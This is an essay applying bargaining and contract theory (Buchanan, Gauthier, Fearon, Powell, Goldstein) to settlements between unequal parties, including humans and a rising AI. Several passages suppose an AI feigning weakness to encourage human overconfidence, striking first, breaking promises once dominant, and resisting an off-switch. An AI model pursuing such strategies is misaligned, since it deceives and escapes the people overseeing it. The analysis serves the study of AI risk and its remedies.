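A common objection is that rules of justice would be very useful to the weaker creatures. Hume seems to count only usefulness within a society, which he thinks requires some degree of equality. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior position, yet they neither take part in the conventions of justice nor benefit from them. If they can understand a rule and resent its absence, it is hard to see why weakness alone should make it impossible to treat them unjustly. Hume's argument explains why the strong adopt rules of property more convincingly than it explains whom they can wrong. The duty of gentleness is not much of a substitute for justice, since he admits that Europeans abandoned humanity as well as justice.

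### Buchanan's starting point

The economist James Buchanan thought that even very unequal people could make contracts. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing his own behavior. Buchanan treats the resulting "natural distribution" as the starting point for any agreement, because until they reach it, neither knows what he would have without an agreement. Both waste effort on theft and defense, so both can gain by agreeing to disarm.

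In Buchanan's theory, rights come from the agreement, and before it people have no right even to what they produce. Someone who lives better by stealing than by working would not accept a rule against theft unless he received something in return. A much stronger side may prefer to let the weak work and then take what they make. The agreement may then resemble slavery, with the weak promising to work for the strong and keeping slightly more than they need to survive, while both sides avoid the losses from fighting. Buchanan concedes that this is a tortuous way to interpret slavery, but he wants his theory to cover every case.

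Buchanan expects the terms to change with the balance of strength. In an example from another chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, A would get 10 units and B 2 without law, and by disarming they reach 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that each would now get 6 without law. B then gains only 1 from respecting the old agreement, while A gains 9, so A may accept 13 and let B have 9 to make B less likely to break it. A shift in strength can also hurt the weaker side. If A had grown so strong that it would get 16 without law and B nothing, A would do better by fighting than by keeping its 15, so B would have to accept less than 7.

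Enforcement also becomes harder as the terms drift from what people could expect from renegotiating. The sons of those who made the agreement feel less bound by it, and the same spending on enforcement deters fewer of them. Buchanan illustrates this with a violation rate that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of all behavior. The community must then spend more on enforcement or revise the agreement.

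Critics object that this starting point rewards whoever has used force most effectively. Buchanan replies that he is not defending the existing division, which matters only because any change has to begin from it. The economist Peter Boettke, in Liberty Fund's online discussion (2013), likewise says that the status quo has no normative weight in Buchanan's theory. This defends Buchanan's predictions well, but he also wants people to evaluate existing rights as if they came from a legitimate contract, and he treats any change without unanimous consent as a breach of it. He allows that some of these rights may prove illegitimate, but their beneficiaries would still have to agree to the change. A conqueror's heirs could therefore veto it, which is hard to justify without giving the status quo some moral weight.

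David Ellerman's *Translatio v Concessio* (2005) describes a long tradition of defending autocracy and slavery as voluntary contracts. People in this tradition condemned coercion and valued consent, so it was not enough for democrats and abolitionists to doubt that the consent was real. They had to show that the contract itself was flawed. One possible flaw is that people can't hand over their judgement, since someone who promises lifelong obedience must still decide each day whether to obey. If that is right, a bargain that made one side the permanent subject of the other would not bind the subject, even if nobody had made a threat.

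### Rawls on threat advantage

John Rawls rejected the idea that a fair division could depend on who can do more damage. He was criticizing a 1955 lecture in which the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians who can hear each other play. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and each would most like to play alone. But Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every evening with little loss to himself, and Braithwaite's solution gives him about six evenings in ten. As in Nash's threat game, the side that would suffer less if talks failed gets more.

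In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objects that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same method would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls thinks Braithwaite lacks a morally acceptable starting point. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later book in which Rawls makes the same complaint. He says there that fair conditions for an agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including political power and wealth. Rawls instead asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, and so didn't know whether they would make the threats or receive them.

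Braithwaite's answer may still be a reasonable forecast of what two such neighbors would agree to. Rawls assumes that people want to live on fair terms with each other, so he gives Matthew no selfish reason to accept fewer evenings. Largely following Hume, he also says that questions of justice arise among people whose powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. He didn't design his theory for a party that can dominate the others.

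### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that fairness is in people's own interest. Like Buchanan, he lets bargainers know who they are and use their talents. But in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he rejects both Buchanan's starting point and the threat point John Harsanyi used. He requires that nobody enter the bargain with gains made by worsening someone else's situation. He adapts this rule, which he calls the proviso, from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that anyone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

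Under Gauthier's proviso, people compare their situation with how they would have fared without any interaction. A fisherman who steals his neighbor's catch makes the neighbor worse off than if the fisherman had never existed, but one who refuses to share his own catch does not. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* contrasts this with Buchanan's view. Gauthier holds that some rights must exist before the bargain, whereas Buchanan holds that they result from it.

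Gauthier defends the proviso with a story about a society of masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on forcing the slaves to work, and the slaves suffer from being forced. Someone notices that both would gain if the masters freed the slaves and the slaves promised to go on serving. Suppose the slaves produce 14 units a year. The masters take 10 and spend 3 on guards, while punishment harms the slaves by the equivalent of 2. Under the new contract, the former slaves hand over 9 and the masters dismiss the guards.

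| Arrangement | Masters | Slaves or former slaves |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 7 | 2 |
| Freedom, and the former slaves keep their promise | 9 | 5 |
| Freedom, and the former slaves stop serving | 0 | 14 |
| Freedom, but the masters keep a force ready at a cost of 1 | 8 | 5 |

Both sides prefer the contract to slavery, so Buchanan's theory would count it as an improvement both could accept. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves get 5 by serving and 14 by stopping. In return for their service, the masters only stopped harming them, and that has already happened, so the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

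Gauthier needs to explain why the weaker side may break a promise made under threat, because he thinks that rational people generally keep agreements even when they could gain by cheating, since others will cooperate only with people they can trust. He answers that it is rational to keep only fair agreements that begin from a fair starting point, a disposition he calls narrow compliance. Someone who would keep any agreement that was better than none would give others a reason to hurt him first and then demand something in return for stopping. The legal scholars Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem with narrow compliance, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, proposes an amended definition to solve it.

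The last row of the table raises a more damaging objection in the masters' case. The former slaves have no reason to serve only if the masters can't easily enslave them again. If the masters keep a small force in reserve, the former slaves must compare 5 from serving with 2 from a return to slavery, so they will probably go on serving. Buchanan explains cooperation between two people in the same way. Each could gain by breaking the agreement alone, but expects the other to respond by returning to the struggle. Gauthier's story therefore shows that a coerced bargain fails when the power to coerce disappears, not that it fails when the violence stops.

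The weaker side also might not want coerced promises to be worthless. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where there is no government, a prisoner who promises a ransom to save his life has a duty to pay it. If captors knew that prisoners never paid, they would have less reason to let them live. Gauthier would reply that if prisoners always paid, more people would take prisoners. Which effect matters more depends on whether refusing to pay would deter the capture. It would deter a bandit who only wants money, but not a conqueror who can profitably take everything anyway.

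### The price of enforcement

A stronger side that imposes harsh terms should subtract the cost of enforcing them from its expected gain. In the running example, war is worth 0.85 to A. Suppose A uses threats to hold B to 0.05, leaving A with 0.95. If B thinks the deal unfair and keeps it only under supervision, A should also consider a more generous deal that B would keep willingly. The table shows how much A could give B under such a deal and still do no worse.

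| Cost to A of enforcing the harsh deal | A's payoff from the harsh deal | Most A would give B for willing compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9499 | 0.0501 |

B's goodwill is worth exactly what A would otherwise spend on enforcement. If A would lose more than 0.10 by enforcing the harsh deal, it would do better to fight than to impose that deal. Making enforcement harder therefore helps B only if B can also offer a deal that A trusts it to keep. People who announced that they would never honor a bargain made under threat might persuade a dominant party not to bargain with them at all.

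The saving is also far too small for A to prefer Gauthier's fair terms in this example. If B holds 0.7 before A makes any threat, and trade would give the two sides an extra 0.2 to share equally, fair terms give A 0.4. Threatening war gets A 0.85. Even if coercion ended all trade, A would choose fair terms only if enforcement used up more than 0.45.

Enforcing the deal is a greater burden for a stronger side that wants labour, because it has to do so every day, than for one that wants land and needs the weaker people to leave only once. In Gauthier's story, the former slaves win by refusing to work, so the story is least reassuring where the weaker side's labour is worthless.

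### When coercion is almost free

Enforcement has usually been expensive because the enforcers are people, who want wages and some of whom sympathize with the people they guard. Buchanan makes a similar point about governments. He thinks they may grow reluctant to punish violations as the terms become harder to justify by the parties' real strength. He accepts that a determined enough government could maintain almost any set of rights, but expects a democratic one to find this more and more difficult.

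A dominant AI that ran its own surveillance and machines would not depend on a separate enforcer who might lose the will to enforce its terms. In the masters' table, if the reserve force reduced their payoff by 0.01 instead of 1, the masters would keep almost all of the 9 and have little reason to offer better terms to get willing service. Gauthier's prudential argument against coercion would then carry almost no weight, unless the masters wanted skilled or inventive work.

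Gauthier can't easily fall back on a moral argument, because he set out to derive morality from what rational people would agree to for their own benefit. On his theory, people have a reason to respect the proviso only if they want others to cooperate with them willingly. Critics have long asked what we would owe to animals and to people with severe disabilities under theories of this kind, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses in its article on contractarianism. At the extreme, the weak in Gauthier's theory are in the same position as Hume's creatures, except that Hume thinks we still have a duty to be gentle to such creatures.

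Anyone who thinks coerced bargains are wrong for some other reason can accept Gauthier's conclusion without accepting his theory. Rawls's complaint about Matthew's trumpet, for example, doesn't depend on how much Matthew loses by playing. On that view, the weaker side has no duty of fairness to keep terms it accepted under threat, though it may have excellent reasons to keep them for its own safety. A stronger side that cared about fairness would also have to discount the weaker side's consent, because accepting 0.05 to avoid a war shows only that the weaker side thinks war would be worse.

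## Why a settlement may not last

A weak side that accepts terms under threat will usually keep them out of fear, but the stronger side has no such fear. If the weaker side expects the stronger one to break a deal later, the two may never make one. This is the commitment problem, which Fearon listed with private information and indivisible prizes as the three reasons why bargaining fails. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell reduces the list to two by arguing that indivisible prizes are also a commitment problem. Two sides can draw lots for a prize they can't divide, but they still need a way to make the loser hand it over.

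### Hidden information

A side usually knows more about its own strength than its opponent does, and it may gain by lying about it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which is about states racing to build superintelligence, Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union made its air force look larger by flying the same fighters over a parade more than once. He also points out that satellites can show how many data centers a rival has, but not what its AI can do.

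The two sides can disagree a little about the odds and still find a deal. The preprint of Goldstein's paper, where a war destroys a fraction d of the prize, gives the range of deals as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d). The upper end is a slip. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d) from a war, so the most it will let A have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With p at 0.9 and d at 0.13, the printed range would run from 0.78 down to 0.09, while the correct one runs from 0.78 to 0.91. Powell gives the same upper end as p(1 − d) + d. It follows that no deal is left when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than

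d / (1 − d)

which is about 0.15 when d is 0.13.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised this problem in an online exchange with Barnett. In his example, an AI faction thinks it will win with 99 per cent probability, while humans put their own chances at 50 per cent. With estimates that far apart, a war would have to destroy about a third of everything for both sides to prefer a deal to fighting. Barnett replied that humans are already irrational and yet most of them are not at war, so he saw no reason why a more rational opponent should make war more likely. Dai answered that people can judge human wars by a long record of earlier ones, but have no such record for a war with AI. His point about evidence seems right to me, though it doesn't show that the two estimates would be as far apart as in his example.

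Goldstein gives several reasons why each side's odds of winning a conflict would be hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside the conditions their developers test them in. The fighting might be mainly digital, with few precedents, and might move far faster than people can follow. He accepts that this difficulty alone doesn't produce disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure. But he expects AIs and humans to analyse evidence differently, and each side may bluff. He also expects many people to keep thinking of AIs as docile tools, so that they feel certain humanity would win and see nobody to bargain with.

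AI capabilities have become harder to measure as systems have improved. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time skilled humans need for it. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it had tested by then had reached about that level. This is only indirect evidence about war, since nobody can calculate a model's chance of victory from the tasks it has completed. But if evaluators can't tell how far a model exceeds their hardest tests, governments will struggle to tell how far it exceeds their defences.

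An AI that expects to be dominant soon, but that humans could still stop, also has a reason to mislead people by looking weak or slow to improve, because people who foresaw its dominance might act at once. This is unusual, since a side that wants better terms today usually gains by looking strong. The AI could therefore encourage human overconfidence.

Better information would not always prevent a war. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength well. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler. Delaney favours more openness about AI capabilities but concedes that learning more about a rival's AI might frighten a country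 more.

### A promise the AI would not keep

Suppose humans and an AI have 1 unit to divide today and another next period, and a war today would decide who gets both. Humans would fight by shutting the AI down, seizing its data centers and deleting its copies. They would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

Humans' value for fighting today = 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1

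The AI's value for fighting today = 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7

The AI will be dominant by next period, with p = 0.99 and c_A = 0.01. Humans can then get at most 1 − 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.02, whatever the AI has promised them. The most the AI can offer them today is the whole of today's unit.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Humans get everything today, then 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Humans get 0.6 in each period | 1.2 | 0.8 |

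Humans therefore fight. Both sides would prefer the deal in the last row, but the AI would break it next period, when it could get 0.98 by fighting and only 0.4 under the deal. Because the AI cannot commit to the deal, it gets 0.7 from the war instead of the 0.8 it would have got from the deal.

Powell's general condition is that war breaks out when the rising side's value for fighting is about to increase by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. Here the AI's value for fighting rises from 0.70 to 0.98, an increase of 0.28, more than the 0.20 that a war today would waste. The difference of 0.08 is the gap between 1.02 and 1.1.

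The example depends on humans having a good chance of winning a war today. If that chance were below 0.56, war would be worth less than 1.02 to them, and the AI could offer them a settlement they preferred to war. This kind of war is therefore most likely before the AI is dominant, and humans are the side with a reason to start it. The AI might anticipate this and strike first.

The example also assumes that a human victory lasts. Winning would be worth less if humans would probably face another such AI soon afterward. Suppose victory secured all of today's unit but only half of the next. Fighting would then be worth 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.8, and humans would prefer to take everything today and accept the loss later. The case for a preventive war therefore depends partly on what would stop people from building such an AI again.

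States do seem to fight to keep rivals from gaining power. Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the view of some scholars that Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from growing stronger. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor as saying that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Chadefaux also notes that pre-emptive wars, where a state strikes because it expects an imminent attack, almost never happen, and suggests that states negotiate their way out of such situations before they become dangerous.

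### Sudden and gradual shifts

Suppose that there are three periods and that the AI grows more slowly. Humans would win a war with probability 0.6 in the first period and 0.4 in the second, and the AI becomes dominant only in the third. Fighting costs each side 0.1 in either of the first two periods. War in the first period is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 to humans.

In the middle period the AI could get 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 by fighting. It will collect 0.98 in the last period anyway, so it needs only 0.12 in the middle period to keep the peace, and humans can have up to 0.88. Humans can therefore get as much as 1 + 0.88 + 0.02 = 1.90 from peace, and a deal is possible. If the AI became dominant in the middle period, peace would be worth at most 1.03 to humans and they would fight. Slower growth in the AI's power gives humans more time to collect while they can still enforce a claim.

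Powell finds that when the prize renews itself indefinitely and both sides are very patient, a single shift in power causes war if it is larger than d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. The same number limits how far the sides can disagree about the odds. If war would destroy 13 per cent of the prize, a shift of more than 0.15 is enough. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. So a less destructive war is easier to trigger here too, because humans who could shut an AI down with little damage would have a stronger motive to do it early.

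Concessions can themselves shift the balance of power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain over territory in every period, where territory won in one period improves a state's odds in a later war. Fearon finds that as long as small transfers of territory change the odds only slightly, the weaker state concedes rather than fights, even though it knows that each concession will lead to another. In each period, the stronger state demands just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between conceding and fighting.

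In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The stronger state then gains a further share c(1 − δ)² of the territory in each period, where c is the weaker state's cost of fighting and δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 received one period later. If δ is 0.9 and fighting would cost the weaker state as much as all the territory yields in one period, it loses one hundredth of the territory each period. A weaker state that begins with half the territory therefore loses all of it after 50 periods without a war. Its income over those periods is worth exactly what it could have expected from fighting at the start.

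The weaker state does better if extra territory matters less in war. When each additional 1% of the territory raises a state's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, the same numbers lead to a stable division in which the weaker state keeps 30%. When extra territory matters more than in the simplest version, the side that starts out ahead eliminates the other or nearly does. An AI that used every new data center and power station to improve its odds of winning would be in this last situation, so people who handed these over piece by piece could avoid war and still lose everything.

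Wei Dai asks how humans could be sure an AI that agreed to peace would not dispossess them once it was stronger, and whether any arrangement could reassure both sides without leaving them as badly off as a war would. He thinks humans who did agree would most likely soon lose what they had, either all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft.

Bargaining can break down if a concession makes the odds of winning a war jump. In Fearon's example, a river or mountain range separates two states, and whichever holds land on the far side has a much better chance of winning. The weaker state may fight to keep the crossing because it can't give up only part of it. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can cause war if the states are patient, but Powell shows that this depends on war's losses becoming negligible compared with the value of a long future. If war destroys a fixed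 fraction d of the prize, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d) for bargaining to break down.

Goldstein expects AI to produce both gradual and sudden shifts in power. Researchers have found that language models become more accurate at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power, which suggests steady growth. But some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AI systems that improve their successors could speed up progress. Even if technical progress is steady, an AI's chances of winning a conflict might change little for years and then rise sharply once it could run a chip supply chain without people, or find and disable a country's nuclear weapons.

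He adds that the sides might have to bargain over power directly. An AI would want the right to improve itself and humans would want an off-switch, and any compromise on either would change each side's odds in the next round.

### Missing stopping points

A war that has started can still stop short of destroying one side. Goldstein treats keeping a war limited as another commitment problem. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back is worthwhile only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

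The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations with the help of focal points, which are conspicuous stopping points that each side expects the other to notice. Examples include a coastline and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other without attacking each other's territory. These limits work best when they apply to both sides, and Goldstein thinks that many would not in a conflict between humans and an AI. For example, an AI may have no civilians, so humans could not offer to spare them in return for the AI sparing human civilians.

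This argument is strongest for the case he has in mind, where the two sides have similar strength and both would lose by fighting a total war. A dominant AI might prefer total war even if it were sure that humans would hold back, and then a boundary such as a coastline would not help. When the sides are closer in strength, the lack of symmetry is a smaller obstacle than he suggests, because AIs depend on physical things. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal that countries publish a price list for attacks, and suggests pairing each human city with a computing cluster. People could draw up such a list before any war.

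His other proposals follow from his three causes of war:

- To reduce disagreement about the odds, governments could test AI for military abilities, run war games and pay for research into how AI systems reach their decisions.
- To slow the shift in power, they could cap the growth of capabilities and bar AI systems from improving other AI systems.
- To create focal points, they could separate civilian from military AIs, or give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

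He also suggests trade, legal rights and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. Some of his proposals work against each other. He wants AIs to reason as humans do, so that both sides judge the odds alike, but he also wants AIs to think very differently from one another, so that they find it hard to combine.

### Who would enforce a remedy

A cap on the AI's growth in power addresses the cause of the problem. Chadefaux studies a two-period model much like the example above and shows that war never occurs if the sides can bargain over power as well as over the prize. The cap must be tighter the more the AI receives now. In the example, humans who got everything today would keep the peace if they could expect 0.1 next period. With c_A still at 0.01, the cap would have to hold the AI's chance of winning to 0.91. If the AI took half of today's unit, humans would need 0.6 next period, and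 the cap would have to hold that chance to 0.41, barely above its present 0.40.

States have made bargains like this. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones, although it could have outbuilt everyone else. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German heavy industry under a common authority. This let Germany grow richer but made it hard for the country to rearm in secret. The authority could fine members but had no force of its own, so its main contribution was early warning of rearmament.

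Chadefaux also explains why such bargains fail. Some capabilities can't be divided, like a first nuclear weapon. If the only concession available is too large, making it leaves the rising side unable to trust the other, as an AI might be if it accepted an off-switch. A side that disarms to satisfy one rival is also weaker against its other rivals, so a company or country that capped its own AI would worry about those that hadn't. Domestic politics can interfere as well. A gunman shot Japan's prime minister in 1930 after he signed a second naval treaty that many on the right regarded as treason. Knowledge is also hard to hand over. Chadefaux argues that it rarely wins wars without material resources, which suggests capping chips and electricity, but better algorithms would make that cap less effective every year. In Mohseni's model, an AI's independence matters more than its capability, so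 a cap should probably cover robots and automated chip factories too.

Humans could enforce a cap on an AI's growth while they controlled the chip factories and data centers, but not after the AI had secretly outgrown the cap. The cap would also have to last indefinitely, and enforcing it that long would be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government."

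Another remedy is a hostage, something the AI values that humans could destroy if it broke the deal. Like any other threat of retaliation, this works by raising c_A. In the example, humans would prefer peace if the AI stood to lose at least 0.08 of next period's unit. The hostage might be money, computing hardware or the only copy of something the AI cared about. But the AI could try to take it back. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding, the hostage would have to be worth 0.8, which is most of what the AI could hope to gain by breaking its promise. The people holding the hostage would be the enforcers, and it is hard to think of a hiding place for them that would stay safe from an AI that could beat everyone.

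Delaney argues that a treaty between states needs a large penalty for breaking it, usually imposed by other countries, and that nobody could impose one on a state whose superintelligence had given it a decisive advantage. He thinks the first state to build a superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. One of his readers put the chance below 10 per cent, partly because it is so difficult to destroy every nuclear weapon that might be used in reply. If the reader is right, treaties could last longer. But no outside enforcer could restrain a dominant AI. If a second AI were strong enough to restrain it, the first would not be dominant, but humans would then need some assurance about the second.

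The last remedy is to obtain commitments while people can still halt development. Humans in the example have their best odds today, and could refuse to let the AI grow until they were satisfied about how it would behave. To accept a deal that gave them 0.6 in each period, they would need to think the AI at least 83 per cent likely to keep its word. If they got everything today and a promise of 0.2 next period, 44 per cent would be enough, although both deals are worth the same in total if the AI keeps them. Humans should therefore ask for as much as possible in advance, in forms that are useful immediately and hard to take back.

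After that, only the AI itself can enforce the settlement. Concern for its reputation would restrain it only if it still needed the trust of somebody who was watching. Otherwise, it would have to be the kind of AI that keeps its promises even when it gains nothing by doing so. Delaney suggests something similar for states, an AI that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries, and hopes that better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to honour a treaty. An equivalent test for AIs would have to distinguish one that will keep its word from one that has learned to look as if it will, and developers would have to run it before the AI became too powerful for them to act on the result.

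## Hierarchy and vassalage as forms of settlement

The settlements discussed so far divide a prize, and each side then runs its own share. Very unequal states have often settled differently. The weaker one keeps its government and most of its land, and in return it pays tribute, follows the stronger one's foreign policy or lets it station troops. Political scientists call this a hierarchy, a lasting relation in which a dominant party holds recognised authority over some of a subordinate's affairs. Vassalage is an older word for much the same thing. A vassal ruler governed his own people but owed his overlord tribute or military service.

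### Direct rule, indirect rule and independence

A conqueror who annexes a territory has to run it. That takes officials, judges and police, who need wages and may not speak the language or know who owns which field. The local ruler already has people who do this work, so it may be cheaper to leave him in place and make demands on him.

Suppose a territory produces 10 a year, and a stronger side, A, could take 6 of that by ruling the territory directly. A also puts a value of 1 on knowing that the territory won't help A's enemies. A can get that assurance by ruling directly or by controlling the local ruler, who would pay tribute of 3. If A leaves the territory independent, it gets only trade worth 1.

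| A's payoff | Administration costs 5, controlling the ruler costs 1 | Administration costs 7, controlling the ruler costs 4 | Both cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect rule (3 + 1 − cost of control) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct rule (6 + 1 − cost of administration) | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Indirect rule is best for A in the first column, independence in the second and direct rule in the third.

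A and the territory can bargain over the tribute. In the first column, A prefers indirect rule to direct rule if the tribute is above 2, and the territory prefers it if the tribute is below 6, the amount direct rule would take. The width of this range, 4, equals the cost of administration minus the cost of controlling the ruler. In the last column these costs are equal, so the range disappears. A would then leave the local ruler in place only for a tribute of 6, which is no better for his people than annexation unless they value self-government for its own sake.

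In *Indirect Rule*, the political scientist David Lake studies American relations with the Caribbean and Central America, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East. The United States typically supports a friendly group inside another country, and the group adopts the policies that Washington wants. Lake finds this more likely when the United States has valuable assets at risk and governing costs are low. High costs can also lead to indirect rule, as the second column shows, depending on which costs are high. High costs of administration make a stronger side prefer a local ruler to its own officials, while high costs of controlling that ruler make it prefer to stay out. Keeping a friendly group in power can be expensive, as the political scientist Benjamin Fordham notes in a review of the book, and the group may also drag its patron into unwanted conflicts.

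### Lake's theory of authority between states

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), Lake set out his general theory that authority can come from an exchange as well as from law, so one state can have authority over another. The dominant state provides order, meaning some security against violence, constant challenges to property and broken promises. In return, subordinate states comply with its demands and come to accept its right to make them. Most scholars of world politics assume that no state has authority over another, because no law above them could grant it.

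This authority has degrees. A state might accept that its protector can forbid it to join other alliances, but not that the protector can order it to fight. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, an article drawn from the same research, measures the degree with data on the United States from 1950 to 2000. He uses two measures of security hierarchy:

- The number of American troops in a country relative to its population. Panama had the highest figure in 1995.
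- How far the country relies on American alliances. An ally of the United States scores lower the more allies it has that the United States does not share, because those allies give it somewhere else to turn.

He measures economic hierarchy by how closely a country ties its currency to the dollar and how much it depends on trade with the United States.

Lake found in 2007 that countries in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence as a share of national income, and took this as a sign that they trade some sovereignty for protection. According to *Rules and Enforcement*, an online teaching text, the result holds for security hierarchy but not for economic hierarchy, perhaps because economic dependence on the United States doesn't guarantee protection. Lake also finds that a dominant state is more likely to help its subordinates than other countries in an international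 crisis. It doesn't promise to help every time, since that would encourage subordinates to be reckless. In return, subordinates tend to follow it into wars. Almost all of Latin America joined the United States in both world wars, often without contributing any forces.

The main weakness in this evidence is that Lake's measures can't separate consent from fear. Troops stationed in a country may protect its government or threaten it. In 1989 the United States used its bases in Panama, the most subordinate country on Lake's scale, to overthrow the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. Other subordinates can also support such operations, as the Organization of American States did in 1965 when it backed the American intervention in the Dominican Republic and sent a small force of its own. Lake reads this support as a sign of legitimacy, but small states might support a neighbour's punishment because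 they fear being next.

A subordinate country that spends little on defence saves money, but its small army gives it less leverage if its protector turns against it.

### China and its tributaries

For several centuries Korea, Vietnam and, at times, Japan sent tribute missions to the Chinese emperor, who gave gifts in return, allowed them to trade and confirmed their rulers in office. In *East Asia before the West*, the political scientist David Kang counts only two large conflicts between China and these three neighbours from 1368 to 1841. In a short 2011 piece about the book for Rorotoko, he credits the rules of the tribute system for this peace and contrasts it with China's constant fighting against nomads on its northern and western frontier. Kang thinks the smaller states adopted Chinese ideas mainly for their own reasons, with little pressure from China.

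The historian Valerie Hansen (2011), in *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System*, welcomed Kang's book but noted his statement that he relied on other scholars' histories rather than primary documents. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *When Anti Eurocentrism Becomes Sinocentrism*, warns that work meant to correct a European bias can introduce a Chinese one. Others dispute how peaceful China was. Yuan-kang Wang argues in *Harmony and War* (2011) that Chinese dynasties attacked when strong and turned to defence when weak, whatever their Confucian officials recommended.

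Two episodes support the critics, at least on how tributary relations began. The Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam in 1406 and made it a Chinese province. After two decades of revolt it withdrew, and Vietnam's new ruler went back to paying tribute. This is close to the first column of the table, since the Vietnamese had shown by fighting that ruling them directly cost more than it brought in. In the winter of 1636–37 the Manchus, who were about to conquer China, invaded Korea. The Korean king had to break with the Ming, pay tribute, supply troops and send two of his sons as hostages, but he kept his throne, and the Manchus did not try to govern his country. Kang doesn't include this war in his two, presumably because the Manchus did not yet rule China.

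Kang has a stronger case that these relations lasted. Korea and China did not fight each other again for more than two centuries, and China never took over Korea's government in that time. But a long peace doesn't show that the weaker side accepted the arrangement as legitimate, since a weaker state in Fearon's model also concedes without a war.

### Finland and the Soviet Union from 1944

Finland lost two wars against the Soviet Union but kept its independence. In the Winter War it held out for 105 days before ceding land along the border in March 1940. In June 1941 it attacked alongside Germany to get the land back. By the time the two countries signed an armistice in Moscow on 19 September 1944, the second war had left about 63,000 Finns and at least 250,000 Soviets dead or missing.

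Finland accepted the 1940 border again, losing parts of Karelia and Salla, and also gave up Petsamo, its outlet to the Arctic Ocean. In all, it lost more than a tenth of its pre-war territory. It leased the Porkkala peninsula, 30 kilometres from Helsinki, to the Soviet navy for 50 years, and promised to deliver ships and machinery worth $300 million at 1938 prices as reparations over six years. It also had to drive the remaining German troops out of Lapland. In a 1948 treaty, it agreed to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finland by Germany or Germany's allies, with Soviet help if necessary.

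In return, Finland kept its parliament, elections, courts and private businesses, along with a small army. Soviet troops did not occupy Finland, apart from the base at Porkkala. An Allied commission under Andrei Zhdanov, a senior Soviet politician, supervised the armistice, but Finns governed the country.

Moscow's motives are still debated, but the drawbacks of doing more were clear. In the spring of 1944 it had demanded $600 million in reparations, and the Finns had refused. Its summer offensive then broke through their lines and took Viipuri, but in July the Finns halted it with the help of German weapons. The Soviet army needed its divisions for the advance on Germany, and a settlement freed them. The settlement also turned Finland's army against the Germans, moved the border away from Leningrad, and gave the Soviet navy a base from which, together with the Estonian coast, it could close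 the approach to the city. The reparations depended on working Finnish factories and shipyards, which an occupation might have disrupted.

In autumn 1939 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all accepted Soviet bases without a fight, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer. The same could have happened to Finland if it had not fought. The comparison is imperfect, because the three countries are smaller and more exposed. But it suggests that a base is a dangerous concession for a country that has not shown that it would inflict heavy losses on an invader.

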